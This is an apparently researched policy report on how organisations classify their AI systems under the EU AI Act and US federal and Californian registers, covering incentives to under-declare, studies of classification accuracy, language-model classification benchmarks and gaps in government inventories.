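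Cheaper compliance would probably help small firms more than lower fines. Some participants at the European Commission study's workshop suggested platforms where small firms could share the cost of a quality system, and others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing.

The AI Act partly rewards self-reporting. When authorities set a fine, they should consider whether the firm itself reported the infringement, whether it cooperated, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. This should help a company that discovers its own honest mistake. But Article 99 sets no fixed discount, so the company's lawyer can't tell it in advance how large a fine to expect if it reports the mistake.

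### Lowering a classification legally

A firm can also try to reduce its duties without making a false statement. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", conduct between avoidance and evasion that follows the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Sandmo points out that a taxpayer normally has to report a transaction openly to benefit from a loophole. A provider that words its system's description to keep it off the AI Act's high-risk list reports nothing, so an outsider can't easily distinguish a clever reading of the law from a lie.

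Narrowing the stated purpose reduces risk if it changes who uses the product and for what. The software firm could turn away recruiters, block bulk uploads of job applications and give up the revenue. Some companies told the Commission's researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether, which is the extreme case. The risk stays the same if the firm changes only its brochure and the same recruiters keep using the same rankings.

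Providers have a second reason to write narrow descriptions. A customer that goes beyond the stated purpose can take over the provider's duties, so *Red Teaming AI Policy* expects some providers to deliberately avoid imagining what customers might do. Responsibility is harder to settle for general-purpose tools. The Commission would hold the provider responsible for any high-risk use that it has not consistently excluded. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT defines its purpose, and may therefore take on the provider's duties. If the provider relies on the law firm's reading and the customer on the Commission's, each can leave those duties to the other.

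**Adding a human sign-off** reduces risk if the person has the time, information and authority to disagree. A recruiter who reads the CV before seeing the score, and sometimes overrules it, provides a real check, unlike one who approves 200 rankings in an hour. If reviewers overturn few rankings, that can suggest they aren't really checking, although they would also overturn few if the program were very accurate.

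A listed use remains high-risk even with a good check, though the check may matter for the exceptions in Article 6, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026). *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes the bolder argument that a program that only gives advice people can ignore is not autonomous enough to count as AI. This argument looks weak because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. If it succeeded, the Act's human oversight requirements would not apply to the program.

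**Splitting a system** reduces risk if the parts work separately. Suppose the firm's AI scores every CV overnight and saves the scores, and an ordinary search program sorts applicants by score in the morning. The recruiter uses only the search program, but the AI has still done the ranking. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this kind of arrangement "reverse AI washing". If removing the AI would change the shortlist, the parts don't work separately.

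### The cost of being open

Some organisations keep quiet about AI for reasons unrelated to fines, such as keeping people's trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people judged someone who either disclosed using AI for a task or did not. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading was 16% lower, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertisements 18% lower, and clients' trust in a graphic designer 20% lower.

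Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the effect. Participants who liked technology penalised disclosure less, but still penalised it. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate.

But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. The same calculation therefore applies to reputation. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, staying silent does less damage on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A law that requires everybody to disclose may help by removing the advantage of staying silent, but only if enough of those who stay silent are caught.

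These experiments measured what people said about trust, not whether they took their business elsewhere. They are also more relevant to notices given to customers and job applicants than to entries in an official register, which few customers will read. A supermarket might be willing to tell a regulator about its program for ranking job applicants but reluctant to tell the applicants.

### Overstating AI to investors

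Companies can also have an incentive to declare more AI than they use, because AI attracts investors. AI washing means exaggerating how much AI a company uses, or presenting human work or simple rules as AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, but it did not have the capabilities it advertised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

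In 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million through false claims about AI. Nate said that its AI completed customers' purchases automatically, but according to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand.

Investors do not yet seem to hold high-risk status against a company. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between German start-ups in different risk categories, but warned that the finding was purely descriptive. A founder may therefore be able to advertise an AI that picks the best candidates with little risk of putting off investors, and still save a lot by telling the regulator that the product is a filing tool.

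An organisation's promotional claims about its AI system could undermine the risk classification it chose, because such claims help to define the system's intended purpose. A claim on the organisation's website counts, but a slide shown privately to investors may not, and the authority would first have to obtain the slide.

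## How accurately people classify AI systems

An organisation that wants to follow the rules can still put its AI in the wrong category. Researchers have rarely tested how often this happens, although many laws depend on organisations classifying their AI correctly. Most studies measure how hard people find the task or how far they agree with one another. Neither shows how accurately people classify AI, because they can be confident, or agree, and still be wrong.

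### Testing people on easy cases

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately 16 people could sort eight AI systems into the four risk levels of the AI Act's 2021 draft: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. (Limited-risk systems mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.) All 16 worked in AI-related fields and received the relevant articles of the draft in advance, and seven had a legal background. Each person classified four systems unaided, then four with a decision tree, a chart of up to 12 questions that ends in a risk level.

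Four of the systems, including a spam filter and a chatbot, were examples from the draft. The other four came from publications that had described them as complicated. The researchers scored accuracy only on the four easy systems from the draft, because only those had known answers. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Correct answers on the easy cases | Unaided | With the decision tree |
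|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 10 of 14 (71%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| No legal background | 11 of 18 (61%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 32 (66%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |

About a third of the unaided answers were wrong, even though the systems were the law's own examples. Random guessing would have got three quarters wrong. There were two more correct answers with the tree, a difference that could easily be chance.

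Some of these errors overstated the risk. Several respondents with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. The answer key is also open to dispute. It classed a system that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, while nearly half of the people using the tree chose limited risk. Those people may have had a reasonable case under the draft Act, because Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the main changes that the adopted Act made to the list of high-risk uses.

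A real provider has more information than a one-line description and more time than the minute and a half that participants spent on each system. But it also has to classify products less obvious than a spam filter, under a final text that has more exceptions than the draft. The earlier worked example used an invented figure, that staff classify 75% of systems correctly, and this experiment gives no reason to think it too low.

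### Difficulty and confidence at one company

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) is the largest study of people using the Act's final text. The researchers built a web tool that leads users through the Act's questions and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. First, 11 of them each classified an AI system from their own work while the researchers watched. The other 67 then used the tool alone.

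Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up questionnaire, and only half of them felt confident about using the tool to classify systems on their own. Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about the EU product laws in Annex I. To answer it, an employee needs to know the scope and procedures of about 20 separate laws.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, not correctness, and give no figure for how many of the 78 people reached the right category. The 46 who reported no difficulty may include some who misread a question without noticing. For example, an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from EU machinery law may assume it means the same in the AI Act, although the definitions differ. Several people in the observed group also answered the question on prohibited uses by imagining how somebody might misuse their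 system, when they should have considered what it was for, and this often led them to the wrong category.

People working alone opened the definitions and examples more than any other help. Only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire the group rated having an expert available very highly. The researchers' explanation is that most people don't need an expert, but those who do value one a lot. Some people may also have needed an expert without realising it.

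The European Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which accompanies the 2026 draft, now offers summaries and practical examples of the kind these employees looked for. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether the summaries and examples help people classify systems more accurately.

An older American experiment suggests that a better form can make a large difference. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) collected more than 1,800 classifications from over 360 people, who used four schemes for describing AI. The better schemes more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate answers compared with the worst. People did better with a summary of the scheme in front of them. They also judged a system's autonomy better when the levels were labelled "action", "decision" and "perception" rather than "high", "medium" and "low". Answers varied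 more when the description gave no specific use, so general-purpose tools may be harder to classify consistently.

### How far experts agree

If only ignorance caused these errors, experts should agree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. Values above 0.8 are satisfactory, and values below 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions.

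In the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, agreement among the seven people with a legal background was 0.51 on the easy cases and 0.20 on the difficult ones. The decision tree lowered it to 0.43 and 0.12. Among the other participants, the tree improved agreement on the easy cases but reduced it on the difficult ones from 0.16 to slightly below zero.

One of the difficult systems estimated how likely offenders were to commit another crime. Some respondents classified it as high-risk because it supported law enforcement. Others, with legal backgrounds, thought the Act prohibited it because they considered offenders a vulnerable group that the Act protects from exploitation. Both sides had read the same articles and roughly understood what the software did. They disagreed about whether the term "vulnerable group" included offenders, and a clearer chart could not have resolved that disagreement.

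*AIReg-Bench* (2025) measured agreement on whether AI systems complied with the Act's requirements, not on which risk category they belonged to. After a training session, six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers assessed excerpts from invented technical documents, with three of them reading each excerpt. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.651, just under the usual minimum. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured expert agreement on risk categories, so the best direct evidence still comes from seven people who read a draft that the EU has since replaced.

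*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's risk levels rest on an abstract assessment that the EU's legislators and the Commission made in advance. People classify a system by comparing its description with the resulting categories. Two lawyers can therefore agree about how much harm a product might do and still disagree about its category, and measuring how dangerous the product is can't settle their disagreement.

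### How much AI is high-risk

With a reliable estimate of the share of AI that is high-risk, regulators could compare their registers against it. The best-known estimates are hard to reconcile, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | High-risk | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | AI applications (a forecast) | 5–15% | – |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 AI systems for business functions | 18% | 40% |
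| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 German start-ups, by riskiest use | 23% | 11% |

The 25% high-risk share given earlier for German start-ups leaves out 69 that the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify. One of them sold software that predicts how batteries will behave. The software might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product, but the institute could not tell from the public description whether it does. The high-risk share would be 34% if all 69 were high-risk and 23% if none were.

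The institute concludes that the Commission's forecast does not apply to German start-ups, but counting companies instead of uses can inflate the high-risk share. The institute collected 2,451 uses, about four per start-up. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, 6% of all uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The share would be much higher if most of those start-ups' uses were high-risk.

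The institute's study did not consider the exceptions in Article 6(3), which would have moved some start-ups to a lower category. It also relied on websites and product material, which companies write to attract customers and which can leave out the details that determine the category. Outsiders did all the classifying, so the study does not measure how accurately or honestly the start-ups would have classified themselves.

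The number of AI systems a company reports is partly a matter of judgement. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance*, a company must first decide whether an AI feature is a system of its own or part of a larger one. A company that counts its recruitment suite as a single system reports one high-risk system out of one, but it may report one out of five if it counts the suite as five systems.

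appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) applied draft versions of the EU AI Act to 106 systems, so its results are mainly of historical interest. It classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk, 42 as unclear and one as possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the unclear systems were high-risk.

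Uncertainty varied greatly between departments. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, whereas seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Some doubts were about whether a bank's software works "on behalf of" a law enforcement authority when the law requires the bank to look for money laundering. Others were about what counts as a component of a product, since software that predicts when a machine will need repair may run on a separate computer.

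The share of undecided cases fell from 40% in 2023 to 11% in 2026. The final text may have resolved some doubts, but the two studies covered different systems and used different information about them. The 2023 study also assumed that a company in doubt would choose the high-risk category to be safe. The compliance costs described in the last section make it at least as plausible that the company would avoid that category.

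### Asking a language model

A small company without a lawyer can ask a language model to classify its product. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, published 339 scenarios for testing how well models do this. They tested one small model, Mistral Small 3.2, which could look up relevant articles of the AI Act.

| Category | Share of cases the model caught | Share of its labels that were right | F1 score |
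|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and is low if either is low. The model was fairly good at recognising high-risk systems but poor at recognising harmless ones, which it often classified as limited-risk. Davvetas and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration, and a small model's score is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

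The scenarios are also much easier than real cases. Another language model wrote them to fit a given category. One prohibited scenario is a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness". That wording closely follows the Act's ban on subliminal techniques, so a model can find the answer by matching phrases. A real vendor would probably call the same product "in-store audio marketing". The CV-ranking program described as a productivity aid for recruiters would be a better test.

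The labels also need checking, because the correct answer for each scenario is the category the researchers had asked for. They acknowledge that some scenarios crossed into another category, such as a high-risk one about manipulating voters that might be prohibited, and that legal experts still need to validate the set. They also based the limited-risk category partly on Article 10, which contains data requirements for high-risk systems, and this may have blurred the categories further.

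The start-up study is a more realistic test. Five language models voted on how to classify each use, and two people then reviewed the result. The models' labels matched the final ones for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. In 55 of the 58 mismatches, the models chose high-risk and the reviewers moved the start-up to a lower category. Without the reviewers, the share of high-risk start-ups would have been 35% instead of 25%.

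The 89.6% probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw each label before deciding. They never moved a start-up to high-risk when the models had placed it lower. The models may have missed no high-risk start-ups, or a plausible explanation for a low label may have given the reviewers little reason to object. Having reviewers classify the start-ups without seeing the labels could have shown which was the case.

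Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested newer assistants on 110 questions that experts had written or revised. The questions mostly test knowledge of the Act rather than the ability to classify products. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search met every marking criterion on 89% of the questions. Only two of the five specialised assistants scored higher overall than all the general-purpose ones.

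The two questions that the assistants failed most often concern classification. One is whether a system that organises or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. Only a clear "no" counted as correct, and "not necessarily" did not, so the assistants failed in 45 of 48 judgements. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this result may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

The assistants' answer, "not necessarily", was arguably better than the marking scheme's "no", because deduplication can qualify for an exception, but not if the system profiles people. A company that followed the marking scheme could under-classify its product in good faith, with an expert's answer to support it.

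### What disagreement does to enforcement

Where experts disagree about which category a system belongs in, an authority can't show that a provider's low classification was dishonest just by disagreeing with it. The provider can answer that a competent lawyer would have reached the same conclusion, which may well be true.

As an example with invented rates, suppose 1,000 providers each have a high-risk product, and 100 of them would file it as low-risk whatever they believed. The other 900 answer honestly. If the product is easy to classify and 5% of the honest providers get it wrong, there are 45 honest mistakes and 100 false filings, so 69% of the low-risk classifications are dishonest. If the product is difficult to classify and 40% of the honest providers get it wrong, there are 360 honest mistakes, and only 22% of the low-risk classifications are dishonest. An official therefore has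 good reason to suspect dishonesty when a provider classifies an easy case, such as a CV-ranking program, as low-risk, but would be wrong about most providers if they suspected the same in a difficult case.

Ambiguity also helps a company that is looking for a particular answer. If three lawyers in ten would call a product low-risk, a company that asks three lawyers independently has about a 66% chance of getting that opinion from at least one of them. It can then file the favourable opinion and leave out the others. An inspector will find it hard to tell this file from that of a company that asked one lawyer and believed the answer.

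An authority can correct a classification without proving dishonesty, so in an ambiguous case it can require the higher category without a fine and publish its reasons. Other providers of similar products can then no longer plausibly say that the correct category was unclear, and a low classification becomes much stronger evidence against them. Before such a decision, the authority needs evidence beyond the legal argument to prove intent, such as an internal email that calls the product a ranking tool while the file calls it a search tool.

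## What governments report about their own AI

Government registers are the best test of self-declaration, because outsiders already know about some of the systems that should be in them. A supermarket can use software to rank job applicants for years without the public knowing, but a prison service's risk score is more likely to appear in regulations, contracts or newspaper articles, and anyone can then check whether the register lists it. Agencies also have no turnover on which to base a fine, so by declaring less they mainly avoid work and embarrassment.

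### California's empty register

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. Under the law, an automated decision system uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must help with or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. The system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

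This definition is broad enough to cover systems that only assist the person deciding, including simple statistical scores, even if the staff who use them would never call them AI.

The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the first report under the law. 198 agencies replied, and none declared a high-risk system. Those that replied included the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, which runs the state's prisons, and the Employment Development Department, which handles unemployment benefits.

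Journalists at CalMatters pointed out that the prison service and the employment department had both used such systems. The prison service gives most inmates a score for their risk of reoffending, and one of its tools is COMPAS. The employment department paused benefits for 1.1 million people in the last week of 2020, after software from Thomson Reuters had scored applicants for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department would not tell the journalists whether it still used the software. Agencies only had to report systems from the past year, so the 2020 episode doesn't prove that what the department reported was false, and the case against it is weaker than the case against the prison service.

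The count of zero was also hard to reconcile with the legislature's cost estimates. Committee staff had estimated that a bill requiring agencies to assess algorithms used for "consequential" decisions, a category much like the register's, would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, couldn't fully explain the discrepancy but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems.

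Porat also told CalMatters that the California Department of Technology knew only what agencies reported. Even when it knew of a contract, it did not know whether or how the agency used the product. Agencies had to interpret the law themselves, and the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers anyone who needs help doing so to their own agency's lawyers.

The prison service must have known about COMPAS, because state regulations require it to use the program. But prison counsellors can override COMPAS, so an official may have misread the definition as excluding programs when a person makes the decision. The employment department's omission is easier to defend, since unemployment benefits are not among the six areas that the law names, although the word "including" leaves that list open. Either agency may have made an honest mistake or left its program out deliberately, and the published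 evidence does not show which.

### What California's second survey could find

The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026 and lists eight systems. The department surveyed 182 agencies; 175 replied and seven had an exception. The total is lower than the year before mainly because California State University answered once instead of campus by campus.

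| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prison service | Assesses inmates' needs and suggests rehabilitation | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prison service | Predicts felony arrests within three years of release | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Prison service | Recommends sanctions and whether to end parole | In use |
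| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in exams | In use |
| Turnitin's AI detector | State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment department | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Department of Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging may appeal to children | In development |
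| Customised GPT | State University | Checks whether job applicants meet minimum requirements | Discontinued |

Some of these systems have serious consequences. An inmate with the highest score on the static risk assessment cannot join the state's community reentry programmes. The prison service cannot change an automated score, so an inmate who disputes it has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

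The prison service was already using COMPAS when the first, empty register was published. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the service has used the program for at least ten years.

According to KPBS, the state says its technology department found more systems because it examined agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with agencies to question them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the department started with the surveys in which an agency had declared a high-risk system. It then prepared questions about those systems, met with the agencies, and either confirmed each system or showed the agency how to withdraw it. Such a meeting could keep COMPAS in the register or remove it, but only after the prison service had declared it.

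An agency that had missed a system could add it in a supplemental survey, but this also depended on the agency coming forward. The department sent detailed instructions and answered agencies' questions during the survey, which may have helped. The embarrassing press coverage of the first report may have helped too.

The meetings led six agencies to withdraw entries for seven systems, with the department's agreement. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. One system was a cybersecurity tool, and another was a camera system whose automated features were switched off. Two transport tools informed research and made no decisions about individuals. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge because outsiders have only its name and a short statement. The agency considers it a compilation of data, which the law exempts.

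Ten agencies declared 15 systems, and the follow-up removed almost half of them. The other 165 agencies that replied declared nothing, and the department does not describe interviewing any of them. Its check was therefore good at correcting agencies that had declared too much, but unlikely to find undeclared systems.

KPBS names several AI projects that are missing from the new list, including an assistant for state employees called Poppy and the State University's contract for ChatGPT. Their absence doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because a general assistant that drafts documents doesn't necessarily influence decisions about people. But general-purpose models can be adapted to do so, as one State University campus did with its now-discontinued GPT for reviewing job applications. The law also exempts the courts and the University of California, so a University of California campus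 using the same exam software as the State University would not have to report it.

California's register contains only high-risk systems, so a system that an agency classifies too low doesn't appear in it. An outsider who finds COMPAS missing can't tell whether the prison service forgot to report it or decided it was not high-risk. The US federal government avoids this problem by listing AI uses at all risk levels and labelling the risky ones.

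### Counting federal AI

The federal inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, which means they need extra safeguards. AI Analytics got the same numbers when it rebuilt its version from OMB's data file. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, also reports them. Another 110 entries have a label for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has determined are not. Searching the file for "high-impact" counts those too, giving 555.

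Agencies marked only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries as deployed. They marked 440 as pilots, 1,479 as not yet deployed and 314 as retired, and the other 338 have none of these statuses in AI Analytics' count.

Sources disagree about how fast the inventory grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives an increase of 105% since 2024, while Brookings gives 69%, because they started from different versions of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). On 17 December 2024, the inventory had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added 376 uses from four late agencies, including 240 from the Department of Justice, bringing the total to 2,133. The 69% figure is better because it compares two nearly complete inventories.

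The choice of version matters even more for risky uses. The Department of Justice's late return added 124 uses that the department had flagged as affecting people's rights or safety, raising the total from 227 in the December version to 351 in the January version. The 445 high-impact uses in 2025 are nearly double the December total and 27% above the January total.

(Government Executive also counts 56 agencies in 2025, where Brookings and AI Analytics count 41. The larger number may include agencies that reported only everyday software, but the article doesn't explain it.)

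Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's reporting had changed and its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development projects. Without NASA in either year, the federal inventory grew by about 51%.

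Hundreds of NASA's entries were missing in 2024 because of how the agency applied an exemption, and nothing suggests that it was hiding them. OMB exempts basic and applied research unless, for example, the purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency's own use. Careful officials could easily disagree about when a research project has that purpose.

The rules also exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing their uses. Any agency can withhold an entry from the public if the law requires it, but OMB does not let agencies do so to avoid embarrassment. According to Brookings, the inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025.

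### Who decides that a use is not high-impact

The high-impact rule comes from memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, health, safety or access to public services. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, predicting whether offenders will reoffend, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs.

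An agency can rebut the presumption without outside approval. One of its officials decides that the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and its justification. However, the Chief AI Officer who supervises these decisions is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

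An agency that successfully argues that a use is not high-impact does not have to test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators or give people a way to appeal.

Many rebuttals depend on the words "principal basis". Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Suppose a fraud score puts a benefit claim at the top of an investigator's pile, and the investigator reads the file and stops the payment. The score clearly influenced the outcome, but the agency can argue that the investigator's reading of the file was the principal basis for stopping the payment.

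OMB does not treat human oversight as an automatic exemption. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the federal personnel office (OPM) tries to specify when human review is enough for an exemption in recruitment. OPM considers the AI's output generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because that review then justifies the decision.

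The CV-ranking program from the earlier examples could therefore fall into different categories depending on who uses it. The European Commission would call it high-risk even if a recruiter checked every ranking. The California Department of Technology gives a very similar program as an example of a system that agencies should report. A US federal agency might be able to rebut the presumption if an official independently reviewed the applications, but the review would have to include low-ranked applicants, because an official who reads only the top 20 CVs has not reviewed the decision to reject everyone else.

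Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more uses, including some that hardly matter, and OMB wants to keep the number of requirements to a minimum. But agencies could apply it more consistently because they would not have to estimate how much weight an official gave to a score.

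OMB's list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 categories. An official who believes that a system only gives advice could conclude that the presumption doesn't apply and label the use not high-impact without writing a justification. Agencies may therefore have ruled out more of the listed uses than the 110 rebutted entries.

Those 110 entries may be correct. There is about one for every four high-impact uses, and OMB allowed rebuttals because it did not expect every use on its list to be high-impact. The entries also form the kind of list recommended earlier, of systems that somebody considered and ruled out.

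### Did agencies lower their classifications?

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged about 207 of these as risky in 2024. They kept 175 in the high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the downgraded uses help FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. Agencies moved eight other uses up to the high-impact category.

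Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The rule had become narrower, so many of these agencies may have applied it correctly. A lower label in 2025 is evidence of under-classification only if the use meets the new definition.

About 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024 have no match in 2025. The agencies may have retired, renamed or removed them. A permanent identification number for each use would show which of these happened, but some agencies don't maintain such numbers.

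Agencies had until early April 2026 to apply the safeguards to their high-impact uses or end those uses. According to FedScoop, several agencies edited their inventories around that time, and some removed high-impact labels. The timing looks suspicious because removing a label could be a way to avoid the work, but some agencies may have checked their labels carefully only when the deadline was near. The written determinations could help show which agencies had a good reason for the change.

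Agencies also differ greatly in how many of their uses they consider risky. The table compares six agencies, using OMB's final count for 2024 and AI Analytics' figures for 2025.

| Agency | Uses, 2024 | Flagged as risky, 2024 | Uses, 2025 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 367 | 215 |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 238 | 55 |
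| Energy | 79 | 3 | 340 | 29 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 0 | 425 | 1 |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 3,611 | 445 |

The Department of Veterans Affairs labels 59% of its AI uses high-impact, and the Department of Health and Human Services labels fewer than 1%. The departments do different work, which explains part of the gap. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of Health and Human Services funds research, regulates or pays for care. But Health and Human Services labels only two uses high-impact, which is surprisingly few given that Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses there. FedScoop found that the department had also downgraded several systems it had previously rated as significant, though the published information did not show whether it was misclassifying them.

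An agency can also have good reason to report no high-impact uses. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists none, which may well be accurate for a department that mostly manages land. NASA told FedScoop that it had examined three possible high-impact uses and found that none met the criteria.

The National Credit Union Administration, a small financial regulator, changed in the opposite direction. It listed 16 uses in 2024 and flagged none. In 2025 it listed six and labelled five of them high-impact, even though the test had become narrower. Either its AI changed substantially in a year or the agency assessed it differently.

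An entry can be correctly labeled and still be incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics counts an established appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact uses. That comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because they have to answer the question about appeals only for fully deployed uses.

### One line for thousands of users

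The inventory contains much less detail about off-the-shelf software. Agencies can report twenty everyday uses collectively. For each of these uses, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives only a yes or no, the product's name and a range for the number of users. The entry for sorting email is "yes", Microsoft 365 Copilot and 1–100 users.

A single line is probably enough for email sorting in a small agency. But an OMB official, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency must still report any high-impact use of such a chatbot separately, but its head office may not know that one of those employees has started using it to compare job applicants. A stricter definition of "high-impact" would not help the head office discover that use.

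Collective reporting also makes the total harder to interpret. Government Executive found 102 individual entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot, so some agencies listed it as a separate entry for a particular task, while others, like the Trade Commission, put it in a table. Two agencies with the same software can therefore report very different numbers of AI uses without either being wrong.

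### What auditors found

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, independently audits the AI inventories that agencies compile. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies for the 2022 financial year. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that omitted the project's stage.

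Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Agencies can therefore declare too much as well as too little, much as the six Californian agencies did.

GAO compared the inventories with the official instructions and looked at supporting data for the uses that agencies had reported. This method is good at finding blank fields and wrong entries but much less likely to reveal a system that an agency left out. The finding about 15 agencies is therefore mostly evidence of poor record-keeping, not of missing AI. Such problems can persist. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory in response to GAO's criticism, and GAO still found gaps.

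GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. As with NASA, the increase could have come from new AI, better reporting or both.

The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government organisations about their AI use and compared their answers with the country's public algorithm register. According to its October 2024 report, 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. Most of these gaps were not violations, because the organisations had not generally been obliged to register their systems. The auditors also found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used, which left no proper basis for classifying those systems by risk.

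The Dutch auditors still depended on what organisations told them, so their count of 433 may be too low. But a second count made for a different purpose shows how incomplete a register is, even when neither count is perfect.

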